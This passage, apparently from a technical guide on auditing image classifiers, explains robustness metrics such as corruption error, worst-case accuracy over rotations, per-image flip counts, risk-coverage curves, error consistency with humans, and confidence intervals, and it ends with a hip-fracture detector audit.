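A model that misclassifies a clean photograph will often misclassify the foggy version too, and the fog isn't to blame for that. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore offer a second score, relative corruption error, which subtracts the error on clean images:

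$$\text{relative } CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

The formula was printed without the inner brackets, so the clean error can appear to be subtracted only once. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) includes the brackets, and the published scores fit only the bracketed version. *PushPull-Net* (2024) uses the term "relative corruption error" differently, for a ratio to a baseline model's errors with nothing subtracted.

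The two scores can disagree about which model is better. In this invented example, the reference model takes AlexNet's place:

| Model | Error on clean images | Error on corrupted images | Corruption error | Increase in points | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 44% | 80% | 100% | 36 | 100% |
| P | 20% | 40% | 50% | 20 | 56% |
| Q | 10% | 36% | 45% | 26 | 72% |

Q has the lower corruption error and P has the lower relative error. If a client has to choose one, Q is the better choice because it makes fewer errors on both clean and corrupted images. P's accuracy drops less under corruption partly because it was already lower on clean images.

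A model's relative error can fall when the model gets worse on clean images. If P's error on clean images rose from 20% to 30% while its error on corrupted images stayed at 40%, its relative error would fall from 56% to 28%. The auditor should therefore set a limit on the clean error too, as with Hu and colleagues' correctness-preservation.

Real classifiers show the same disagreement. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, much better than AlexNet's 100%, but its mean relative error is 105.0%, which is slightly worse. The published figures imply that AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% on clean images to about 79% on corrupted ones, and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to about 61%. ResNet-50 is wrong far less often, but corruption raises its error by about 37 points, compared with 35 for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness to corruption "in itself has barely changed" between the two.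 That is a fair reading of the relative score, but ResNet-50 is still the better choice for classifying blurry photographs.

The relative score can also be unstable when a corruption hardly affects the reference model. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points, so dividing by 17 makes small differences between other models look large. SqueezeNet, a small network, has a relative error of 229% on JPEG, and this one corruption raises its mean from about 110% to 118%. If the audit is meant to measure the damage from fog, it's simpler to report the increase in percentage points. In the table, that would be 20 points for P and 26 for Q.

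### Average and worst-case accuracy over angles

ImageNet-C's scores are averages, so a model can make up for an error on one version of a photograph by getting another version right. Worst-case scoring doesn't allow this. It counts an image as right only if the model is right on every version. For N images at K angles, let r_{ik} be 1 if the model is right on image i at angle k, and 0 otherwise. Then

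$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{ik}, \qquad \text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{k}\, r_{ik}$$

Suppose a model is tested on ten images, each at three angles, and misclassifies one image at each angle, a different one each time. It gets 27 of 30 right, so its average accuracy is 90%. Only seven images are right at all three angles, so its worst-case accuracy is 70%. It would meet an 85% requirement for average accuracy but not for worst-case accuracy. If it had misclassified the same image at every angle, both figures would be 90%.

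Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly at every angle, so it can be lower than the accuracy at the worst single angle. In the example, the model gets nine of ten images right at each angle, so its accuracy at the worst angle is 90%. A requirement that says only "worst angle" leaves room for dispute about which measure it means.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured both kinds of accuracy for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. They rotated whole photographs by up to 30 degrees in either direction, and tried 31 angles, two degrees apart, to find the worst case.

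| Training | Unrotated | One random angle | Worst of 31 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.96% | 67.90% | 44.98% |
| Random rotations up to 30 degrees, with shifts | 65.96% | 69.28% | 47.25% |
| Random rotations up to 40 degrees, with shifts | 66.19% | 68.88% | 48.72% |
| The hardest of ten random rotations and shifts, up to 30 degrees | 76.14% | 73.74% | 61.06% |

The standard network loses 8 points at a random angle but 31 in the worst case. Training on random rotations barely improves the worst case and lowers the score on unrotated images by 10 points. Training on the hardest of ten versions does much better on both. Of the two networks trained on random rotations, the 30-degree one has the higher average and the 40-degree one has the higher worst-case score, though the differences are small.

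Worst-case accuracy is so much lower because the angles that cause errors are often scattered. A network can be right at 10 degrees, wrong at 12 and right again at 14. An auditor who tests only 0 and 30 degrees will miss many of these failures.

Adding angles can only lower worst-case accuracy, so the figure means little without the list of angles. When Engstrom and colleagues combined the 31 rotations with 25 small shifts, the standard network classified all 775 versions correctly for only 31.42% of the images. Testing ten random versions per image missed some of these errors and gave a higher accuracy of 47.83%. A search that used the network's gradients to find harder versions missed the most, giving 63.12%, because it kept getting stuck. For rotations and shifts, trying every combination on a grid is the most reliable method. The grid doesn't have to be extremely fine. In a similar test,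 *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) found only slightly lower accuracy with 7,500 versions than with a coarser grid.

How the software fills the corners also matters. Rotation cuts off parts of the photograph and leaves black areas in the frame. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the missing parts caused the errors by placing the photographs on a larger black canvas, so nothing was cut off, and training networks on these images. Worst-case accuracy over rotations was even lower, at 23.81% for the standard network.

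Worst-case scores can overstate the effect of a distortion when a multimodal model's answers vary at random. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 1% of the time at any angle, by chance. Over 31 angles, it will misclassify at least one version of 27% of the images, even though rotation has no effect on it. The auditor can measure this chance error by sending each unrotated image 31 times and scoring the answers in the same way.

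Average accuracy suits a requirement about the total number of errors, for example in software that sorts a photo archive, where each mislabelled picture needs one correction. Worst-case accuracy suits a system that somebody may try to fool. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter, for example, can try different tilts until one gets through. Worst-case accuracy also suits a system where one wrong answer during an encounter is enough to cause harm, such as a car that brakes for a misread object. But if the car combines several camera frames before it acts, the auditor should score the combined answer.

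A middle course is to count how many versions of each image the model misclassifies. Engstrom and colleagues plotted how many images a model misclassifies in at least a given share of their versions, and found that most images are misclassified in only a few. A client could require, for instance, that the model classify 90% of images correctly at 28 or more of the 31 angles.

### The strength at which a model first fails

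Distortions such as snow or fog can be ordered from weak to strong, and averaging errors over all strengths hides how the errors change along that order. In a hypothetical test with five strengths of fog, model A is right on every picture up to strength 3 and wrong on every picture at strengths 4 and 5. Model B is wrong on the same 40% of the pictures at every strength. Both average 40% errors, but if the client's pictures never contain fog above strength 3, the relevant error rates are 0% for A and 40% for B.

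Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, propose a score that separates such models. The failure point of an image is the lowest strength at which the model misclassifies it:

$$s_i = \min\{\, s : f(x_i(s)) \neq y_i \,\}$$

Here x_i(s) is image i with the distortion at strength s, f is the classifier and y_i is the reference label. In the fog example, all of A's failure points are at 4, while 40% of B's are at the lowest strength and the remaining pictures have none. (The smallest turn that fooled the classifier of Alcorn and colleagues is a failure point for rotation.)

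Dünkel and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes with 14 kinds of change, including snow, fog and a cartoon style. They applied each change at six levels from 0 to 2.5, with about 32,000 pictures per level, and tested more than 40 classifiers. Failures built up gradually with snow, but most failures with the cartoon style began at around 1.5. The researchers suggest that classifiers may have switched to "comic book", an ImageNet class. If so, an auditor should check those answers before counting them as errors, because "comic book" isn't an absurd label for a cartoon.

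The best model can also depend on the strength of the distortion. On unchanged pictures, ConvNeXt V2, a classifier fine-tuned on ImageNet, was right 93% of the time and a large CLIP model 88%. ConvNeXt V2 still led at level 2, by 87% to 86%, but at level 2.5 CLIP led by 83% to 82%. Dünkel and colleagues also found that the ranking changed with strength under ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, and they advise reporting accuracy at each strength instead of one aggregate.

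A failure point doesn't show what happens at higher strengths. A model that fails at strength 2 and recovers at 3 gets the same failure point as one that fails from 2 onwards. The share of images with a failure point at or below some strength is therefore a worst-case error rate over all strengths up to that one, and can be higher than the error rate at that strength alone. Averaging failure points is a bad idea because images on which the model never fails don't have one. It's better to report the share of images on which the model has failed by each strength, up to the limit of the human-tolerated range.

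### The choice of conditions

All of these scores depend on which distortions the auditor includes. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, tested one ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images with all 15 corruptions at three strengths. Its error rate ranged from 24.7% for the mildest brightness change to 93.0% for the strongest impulse noise. An auditor who used only those two conditions could get any error rate between them by changing the share of noisy images. If the limit were 40%, the model would pass with a fifth of the images noisy (38.4%) and fail with three tenths noisy (45.2%).

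ImageNet-C's builders chose to include four weather effects and three kinds of noise, but no camera encounters exactly that mix. A developer can also train a model on one kind of distortion that the test happens to include. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* trains models on noise-like changes, so it reports a second average that leaves out the noise corruptions. Other test sets use different mixes. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes one, ImageNet-3DCC, that uses the three-dimensional layout of a scene to make fog and blur more realistic. But Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* that any fixed benchmark covers only some real conditions.

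If one model makes fewer errors than another under every condition, it also makes fewer under any mix of them, because the overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates under each condition. If each model does better under some conditions, the ranking depends on the mix. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, one version of the VGG-19 network has a better mCE than ResNet-18 (81.6% against 84.7%), but ResNet-18 is better on pixelated images. If a camera produced only pixelated images and images with altered brightness, ResNet-18 would make fewer errors when more than about 56% of the images were pixelated.

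This shortcut doesn't work for every kind of score. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared confidence scores by how well they rank a classifier's wrong answers above its right ones. When corruptions are mixed, this includes ranking a wrong answer on a foggy picture against a right answer on a noisy one, so a score that wins on each corruption separately can still lose on the mix. In 14 comparisons, one score won on all 15 corruptions in a first set of images. On a second set, they confirmed that it won under every mix in only ten of the 14. They found a mix that reversed one comparison and couldn't settle the other three.

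### Weighting by how often conditions occur

Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption in terms of how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but their score gives all 15 the same weight. It also leaves out clean pictures, which are what most cameras mostly produce. An auditor with data on the client's camera can use the real frequencies instead. If condition c makes up a share w_c of the pictures, and the shares add up to 1,

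$$\text{weighted error} = \sum_{c} w_c E_c$$

The table applies this to a hypothetical traffic camera, using ResNet-50 error rates calculated from Hendrycks and Dietterich's results and averaged over the five distortion strengths.

| Condition | Error rate | Share in a typical year | Share in a foggy winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 24% | 80% | 58% |
| Altered brightness | 32% | 12% | 12% |
| Fog | 54% | 5% | 20% |
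| Impulse noise | 77% | 3% | 10% |
| **Weighted error** | | **28%** | **36%** |

With a limit of 35%, the model passes for a typical year and fails for a foggy winter. Equal weights would give 47%, a clear fail, but that figure is of little use for judging the model on this camera. Even the weighted figures are probably too high if most real fog is light, because ImageNet-C gives the strongest fog the same weight as the weakest. The auditor can correct this by weighting the fog strengths as well.

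Rare conditions have little effect on a weighted average. If the model misclassified every noisy picture, its error rate for the typical year would rise by less than one percentage point. An audit focused mainly on overturned vehicles therefore needs a separate limit for them, such as an error rate of at most 10%.

The weights should come from the client's footage or maintenance records, and the auditor should fix them before seeing any results. Movahhedrad and colleagues make the same point about ranges of mixes, since choosing a convenient range afterwards changes the claim. If the client is unsure how much fog to expect, the auditor can agree on a range with them, such as 5% to 20%, and require the model to pass across the whole range. If the extra fog replaces clear weather and the other shares stay the same, the weighted error rate changes linearly with the share of fog, so the auditor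 only needs to check the two ends of the range.

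## Comparing predictions image by image

To find out whether a model fails on the same pictures in fog as in clear weather, an auditor has to compare the prediction for each foggy picture with the prediction for its clean original. The error rates alone don't show this. Suppose a model is right on 85 of 100 clean photographs and on 75 of their foggy copies. The fog may have caused ten new errors and changed nothing else, or it may have caused 25 new errors and removed all 15 old ones.

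### Five outcomes for an image and its copy

Wei and colleagues sort each pair of predictions into one of five outcomes. The last column gives one way the 100 photographs could divide among these outcomes.

| Outcome | Clean image | Distorted copy | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful flip (h) | Right | Wrong | 15 |
| Correction (r) | Wrong | Right | 5 |
| Persistent error (s) | Wrong | The same wrong label | 4 |
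| Changed error (w) | Wrong | A different wrong label | 6 |
| Retained correctness (k) | Right | Right | 70 |

If the letters stand for shares of all images, a₀ for accuracy on clean images, a₁ for accuracy on distorted ones and F for the label-change rate (the share of images whose predicted label changes), then

$$a_0 = h + k, \qquad a_1 = r + k, \qquad a_0 - a_1 = h - r, \qquad F = h + r + w$$

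In this example, accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, but the label changes on 26 images. Fifteen correct labels become wrong and five wrong labels become correct, which produces the net drop of ten points.

Suppose a client requires that fog cause harmful flips in no more than 12% of the pictures. An auditor who knows only the two accuracies, 85% and 75%, might report the difference of 10% and wrongly pass the model, when the true figure is 15%. Reporting the label-change rate as well would help, but with these accuracies, 26 changed labels could include anywhere from 11 to 18 harmful flips. The auditor should therefore report all five counts.

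These identities assume one right label per image. Under multi-label scoring, a model can change its answer from "laptop" to "desk" and be right both times, so the auditor needs a sixth outcome for such changes. If a multimodal model's answers vary at random, the auditor can send each clean image twice to measure how often the label changes without any distortion.

### Changed answers in multimodal models

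In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 13 multimodal models' answers on clean and corrupted versions of the same pictures. Their test set, Bench-C, has 849 multiple-choice questions about pictures, and they applied 19 kinds of corruption to each picture at five strengths. Across all pairs of clean and corrupted pictures, the models were right both times on 39.9%, went from right to wrong on 12.0%, went from wrong to right on 4.8%, and were wrong both times on 43.2%. Accuracy fell by only 7.2 points, from 52.0% to 44.7%, but nearly a quarter of the answers that had been right became wrong.

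The formula for F can be used to split the pairs that were wrong both times into changed errors and persistent errors. The published results imply that the models changed their answers on about 23.8% of the pairs. Subtracting the harmful flips and corrections leaves about 7% for changed errors, so persistent errors make up about 36%.

Many of the corrections may have been luck. When a model changed a wrong answer, its new answer was right about 41% of the time. On a question with four options, a random pick from the other three would be right 33% of the time. Sui and colleagues also interpret these corrections more as a sign of instability than of robustness.

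These shares don't show how often corruption causes failures in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions on which corruption changed the answers of three small models, so answers change more often in Bench-C than in a random set of questions.

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) examined harmful flips across a wider range of distortions. On MMBench, a general multiple-choice test, distortions that moved or resampled parts of the picture caused substantially more harmful flips than changes to colour, brightness or noise did. How bad a picture looked was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell. Across nine models, a strong change in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest setting of glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1.

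Mirroring the pictures top to bottom lowered scores by 10.3 points, but some of that drop may come from incorrect reference answers. Saxena and colleagues kept the original questions and answers, and mirroring a picture can change the right answer to a question about where something is. An auditor should check the reference labels of mirrored pictures before counting harmful flips.

### Accepted errors and lost acceptance

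Many systems act on a prediction only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise reject it or pass the picture to a person. Distortion can then cause trouble even when the label stays right. If the confidence of a correct answer falls below the threshold, the system stops acting on it, which Wei and colleagues call lost acceptance. A wrong answer at or above the threshold is an accepted error. With τ for the threshold, S_i and S′_i for the confidence on image i before and after distortion, and ŷ_i and ŷ′_i for the two predictions, the rates are

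$$\text{accepted errors} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}'_i \neq y_i,\; S'_i \ge \tau]$$

$$\text{lost acceptance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}'_i = y_i,\; S_i \ge \tau,\; S'_i < \tau]$$

Even the five counts can hide which of these failures happened to which image. Wei and colleagues show this with two images and a threshold of 0.8. The table below uses their numbers and adds class names. Both images show school buses, and each cell gives the prediction before and after distortion.

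| Picture | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Bus 1 | School bus (0.9), then school bus (0.6) | School bus (0.9), then snowplow (0.8) |
| Bus 2 | School bus (0.6), then snowplow (0.8) | School bus (0.6), then school bus (0.6) |

Both cases have one harmful flip and one retained correct answer, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. In case A, the system loses its accepted correct answer on bus 1 and makes an accepted error on bus 2, which it had previously passed to a person. In case B, the accepted error is on bus 1, which the system had handled correctly without help. The auditor could have anticipated the failure from low confidence on the clean picture in case A but not in case B.

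To check a limit on the total number of accepted errors, the auditor can count the errors on the distorted pictures alone, without matched pairs. The auditor needs matched pairs when the client wants to know whether distortion breaks decisions that the system got right on the original pictures. The five counts are often not enough to answer that question, so the auditor should save the label and confidence for every picture and its distorted copy.

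For a multimodal model that returns only text, the auditor can send the same question several times and estimate the model's confidence from how often the most common answer appears. Sui and colleagues include a similar sampling method in their code for models whose scores aren't available. The repeated queries add to the cost, and the estimate depends on the prompt and the number of repeats.

### Choosing which pictures to test physically

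Software can blur thousands of pictures quickly, but printing and rephotographing them takes time. Wei and colleagues tested whether a model's responses to synthetic corruptions could help identify the pictures worth that effort. They used 44 classifiers and ImageNet pictures that had already been rephotographed from screens and from prints. For each picture that a classifier labelled correctly when clean, they applied 18 synthetic corruptions and averaged the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. They ranked the pictures with the lowest averages as riskiest.

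The table shows what share of the real failures lay among the riskiest 20% of pictures, under mild conditions:

| How the pictures were ranked | Failures found, screens | Failures found, prints |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 18 synthetic corruptions | 67% | 45% |
| Average over 18 geometric and brightness changes | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the clean picture | 58% | 36% |
| At random (expected) | 20% | 20% |

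The ranking reflects the individual picture as well as its class. When Wei and colleagues gave pictures the scores of other pictures from the same class, the ranking was only slightly better than chance.

The method is most useful when conditions are mild. Under the most extreme print conditions, the ranking was close to random, and so many pictures failed that choosing among them made little difference. People haven't yet checked the labels of the rephotographed pictures, so some of the "failures" may be pictures that nobody could recognise.

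An auditor can use this ranking to find failures but not to estimate an error rate. Suppose a model would fail on 100 of 500 printed pictures. At the rate in the table, the riskiest 100 would contain 45 of those failures. If the auditor tested only those 100, the measured error rate would be 45%, although the true rate is 20%. To check a requirement about the error rate, the auditor needs a random sample of the pictures.

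### Risk and coverage

The number of accepted errors depends on the threshold. A risk-coverage curve shows how a model performs at every threshold. Coverage is the share of predictions the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. To draw the curve, the auditor sorts the predictions from most to least confident and accepts them one at a time.

Here are five invented predictions with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55, of which the second and the last are wrong:

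| Threshold | Coverage | Errors accepted | Errors as a share of accepted predictions | Errors as a share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 40% | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.70 | 80% | 1 | 25% | 20% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 2 | 40% | 40% |

A requirement of "at most 25% errors" could apply to accepted predictions or to all pictures. At a threshold of 0.80, the model fails under the first reading (33%) and passes under the second (20%). A limit on all pictures also needs a minimum coverage, because a system that rejects every picture would otherwise pass.

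Researchers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it. If e_n is the number of errors among the n most confident predictions, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) and the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) are approximately

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{e_n}{n}, \qquad \text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{e_n}{N}$$

These are the averages of the last two columns, 29.7% and 20%. Lower is better for both.

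A model can get a low AURC just by making few errors, even if its confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Excess AURC corrects for this by subtracting the area that a perfect ranking would have with the same number of errors. If the two wrong predictions in the example had the lowest confidence, the AURC would be 13%, so the excess is 16.7 percentage points.

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) use these measures to evaluate CANARY, a method for catching confident failures. CANARY takes the numbers that a classifier computes just before its raw scores and measures how closely they resemble those for correctly classified training pictures of the predicted class, focusing on variation that has little effect on confidence. It then combines this similarity with ordinary confidence. The table shows three of their classifiers, averaged over 77 test conditions that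 include every ImageNet-C corruption and strength. All values are in thousandths.

| Classifier | Excess AURC, confidence alone | Excess AURC, CANARY | AUGRC, confidence alone | AUGRC, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 61.4 | 56.9 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.5 | 78.0 | 155.3 | 153.3 |

With confidence alone, ViT-B/16 is better than ConvNeXt-B on excess AURC but worse on AUGRC, probably because ConvNeXt-B makes slightly fewer errors overall, which lowers its AUGRC but does not improve its excess AURC. AUGRC is closer to what a client cares about when choosing between whole systems, while excess AURC is better for testing whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

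CANARY matched or improved on plain confidence in 382 of 385 combinations of classifier and condition, measured by excess AURC. The gains are reliable but small: even for EfficientNet-B4, where CANARY helped most, accepted errors averaged over all thresholds fell only from 15.5% to 15.3% of the pictures. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the method can't catch an error when a picture's features are entirely typical of the wrong class. If an overturned bus produces the same features as a real snowplow, for example, CANARY will accept the error.

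The area under the curve averages over thresholds that the client may never use. For an audit of a deployed system, the most useful figures are the coverage and the accepted errors at the system's own threshold, measured separately on clean and distorted pictures.

### Whether models and people fail on the same pictures

The same image-by-image approach can compare a model with a person. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency for this. It applies Cohen's kappa, the agreement score used earlier for annotators, to whether each answer is right or wrong. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂, independent observers would both be right or both be wrong on a share of trials equal to

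$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

and with c_obs for the share on which they actually agree in this sense, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person and a model are each right on 80% of trials and agree on 84%. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.5. Both are wrong on 12 out of 100 trials, compared with 4 if their errors were independent.

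High consistency can be a drawback when a person checks the model's answers. If the person in this example reviews them independently, they will be right on only 8 of the model's 20 errors, compared with 16 if the two sets of errors were independent. A client who relies on human review may therefore prefer a model that fails on different pictures from the reviewer.

Error consistency ignores which wrong label each observer gave. If a person calls a bus a "minibus" and a model calls it a "punching bag", the trial counts as agreement because both are wrong. An auditor who cares about the labels can compare them directly on the images both observers got wrong, or use a version of kappa that Goel and colleagues proposed in 2025, which compares the answers themselves.

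Kappa is also hard to interpret when accuracies differ widely. In the pose experiment by Ollikka and colleagues, people with unlimited time were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects and the pure-vision networks on 67.1%. With those accuracies, kappa can't exceed about 0.04, even if the networks fail on every picture that people get wrong. People who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds make a fairer comparison, because their accuracy of 69.8% allows a kappa of up to about 0.94.

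Ollikka and colleagues compared predictions image by image and found that the five networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's. All five networks chose "matchstick" for a stretcher that most people recognised, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks. The networks also correctly identified some pictures of jellyfish that most people got wrong. Ignoring which wrong label was chosen doesn't matter in this experiment, because each question offered only one wrong answer.

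The difference may be less certain than the reported p-value of 0.0004 suggests. The test treats 30 pairs of observers as independent, although the same five networks and four groups of people appear in them repeatedly. The choice of pictures also matters, because the ones that EfficientNet had failed on were harder for these five networks but not for people. That would give two networks a kappa of about 0.08 even if their errors were otherwise unrelated.

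Geirhos and colleagues had found a similar pattern without selecting pictures in this way. Networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another, and on two of the three sets of altered pictures, the consistency between networks and people was close to zero. The networks were older, so the result is weak evidence about current multimodal models.

### How many trials error consistency needs

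Error consistency is a noisy measure, and many studies have reported it without a margin of error. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate one by bootstrapping. The auditor draws a new set of trials at random from the original trials, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa. After doing this many times, the auditor takes the range of the middle 95% of the results as the margin of error.

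In their simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, these ranges were still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. The width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so it would be about 0.4 for two observers compared on the 96 rotated pictures of Ollikka and colleagues. If an audit required a kappa of at least 0.4, a measured value of 0.5 would barely be enough with 400 trials and would be clearly inconclusive with 96.

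Klein and colleagues reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 models with people on distorted pictures. They still found that people were more consistent with one another than with the models, but much of the models' ranking was uncertain because the ranges of neighbouring models overlapped. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their similarity to human and animal vision, any of the top ten could have ranked second in consistency with people.

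They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and images hard enough to bring accuracy down to about 75%, and no higher than 90%. Near-perfect accuracy leaves too few errors to compare. Kappa is zero if only one observer makes errors, however many there are, and undefined if neither makes any.

They also offer a simple way to interpret kappa when both observers are equally accurate. Kappa would be 0.5 if one observer copied the other's success or failure on half of the trials and performed independently on the rest. In the example with 80% accuracy, the observers always agree on the copied half and agree on 68% of the other half, which gives the observed 84% agreement.

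## From error counts to an audit verdict

An audit has to end in a verdict, such as "model A meets the requirement" or "model B is the safer choice", and the same answers can support opposite verdicts. In an invented example, an auditor tests two models on 1,000 tilted photographs. Model A's answer differs from the reference label on 200 of them and model B's on 170. Reviewers check these apparent errors, overturn the ones where the model was right, and rate the rest as minor or major.

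| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent errors | 200 | 170 | B |
| Overturned on review | 80 | 30 | |
| Confirmed errors | 120 | 140 | A |
| Minor errors | 90 | 80 | |
| Major errors | 30 | 60 | A |
| Major errors that the system would act on | 25 | 10 | B |

B has higher top-1 accuracy than A, at 83% to 80%. After review, A leads by 88% to 86% and makes half as many major errors as B. But if the system acts only on answers above a confidence threshold, 25 of A's major errors are accepted errors, compared with 10 of B's, so B leads again.

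Which row the auditor should use depends on what the client will do with the answers. If staff check every answer, A is better, because they will have to catch 30 major errors rather than 60. If the system acts on its own, B is better, provided enough of its answers meet the confidence threshold. Suppose B's confidence is below the threshold on 500 of its 860 right answers. Then B has few accepted errors partly because so many of its answers are rejected, and a higher threshold might have reduced A's accepted errors as much. The auditor should compare the two models at thresholds where the same share of pictures get an accepted answer.

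### How much of the difference could be chance

With a different 1,000 photographs, all these counts would have come out somewhat differently. A 95% interval shows how far a measured rate could plausibly be from the true one. For x errors on N images, with p = x/N and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}}$$

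It works better for rare errors than the simpler formula in most textbooks, which can give a lower limit below zero.

| Rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors | 3.0% (2.1% to 4.3%) | 6.0% (4.7% to 7.6%) |
| Accepted major errors | 2.5% (1.7% to 3.7%) | 1.0% (0.5% to 1.8%) |

The two intervals for accepted errors overlap slightly, and it's tempting to call that a tie. But overlapping intervals are a poor test of a difference, particularly when both models saw the same pictures. It's better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. If b is the number of images that only one model gets wrong and c the number that only the other gets wrong, the interval is approximately

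$$\frac{b-c}{N} \pm \frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

Images that both models get wrong don't count in the comparison. The counts above don't show how many errors the models share, so the next table gives the widest possible interval, which comes from assuming that they share none.

| Measure | Leader | Lead in points | Widest 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | B | 3.0 | −0.8 to 6.8 |
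| Accuracy after review | A | 2.0 | −1.2 to 5.2 |
| Major errors | A | 3.0 | 1.1 to 4.9 |
| Accepted major errors | B | 1.5 | 0.3 to 2.7 |

So A's lead on major errors and B's lead on accepted ones hold up however the errors overlap, but the two leads in accuracy depend on the overlap. B's lead in top-1 accuracy would hold up if the models shared at least 68 apparent errors, and A's lead after review would hold up if they shared at least 78 confirmed errors. Unrelated models would share about 34 apparent errors and 17 confirmed ones. Networks often fail on the same pictures, so overlaps of 68 and 78 are possible, and an auditor who has saved the predictions can count the shared errors.

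These intervals account for chance in which photographs were in the test, but not for the reviewers' judgement, which may matter more. If the reviewers had rated 11 of A's 90 minor errors as major, A would have 41 major errors to the other model's 60, and the widest interval for A's lead would include zero.

The formulas also assume 1,000 separate photographs. If the auditor had instead tilted each of 100 photographs in ten ways, and A tended to get all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the test would give little more information than 100 separate photographs. The interval for A's major errors would then run from about 1.0% to 8.5%.

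A requirement should specify how to treat this uncertainty. If the limit is 5% major errors, A passes because its whole interval is below 5%. B's measured rate is too high, but its true rate could be 4.7%. The strict option is to require the upper end of the interval to be under the limit, which makes the supplier bear the risk that an acceptable model fails because the test was small.

"No major errors" is hard to verify with a small sample. A model that makes no major errors on 50 pictures could still have a true rate of almost 6%. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in N pictures are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/N, so 1,000 pictures without a major error lower that limit to about 0.3%.

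### An audit of a hip-fracture detector

Medicine has some of the most detailed published audits of image models. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays. They used 200 hips with fractures and 200 without, all from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. The main measure was the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen fractured hip a higher score than a randomly chosen unbroken one. The model's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists.

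At the chosen threshold, the model missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, an error rate of 2.5%. A radiologist then reviewed all ten errors for patterns. Bones deformed by Paget's disease or other conditions seemed to appear too often, so the team searched the whole test set for such cases. They found six, of which the model had misclassified three.

An error rate of 50% on six cases has a wide interval, from 19% to 81%. The evidence is even weaker than this interval suggests, because the team noticed the pattern in the same errors that they then used to measure it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge this and describe such subgroup tests as a way to discover problems. An auditor who finds a pattern like this should collect new pictures of deformed bones before estimating the error rate for them.

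Another of the ten errors was a badly displaced fracture, which a doctor would find easy to see. The model's AUC for moderately and severely displaced fractures was still 1.000 after rounding, because AUC only measures whether fractures score higher than unbroken hips. A fracture can score higher than every unbroken hip and still fall below the threshold.

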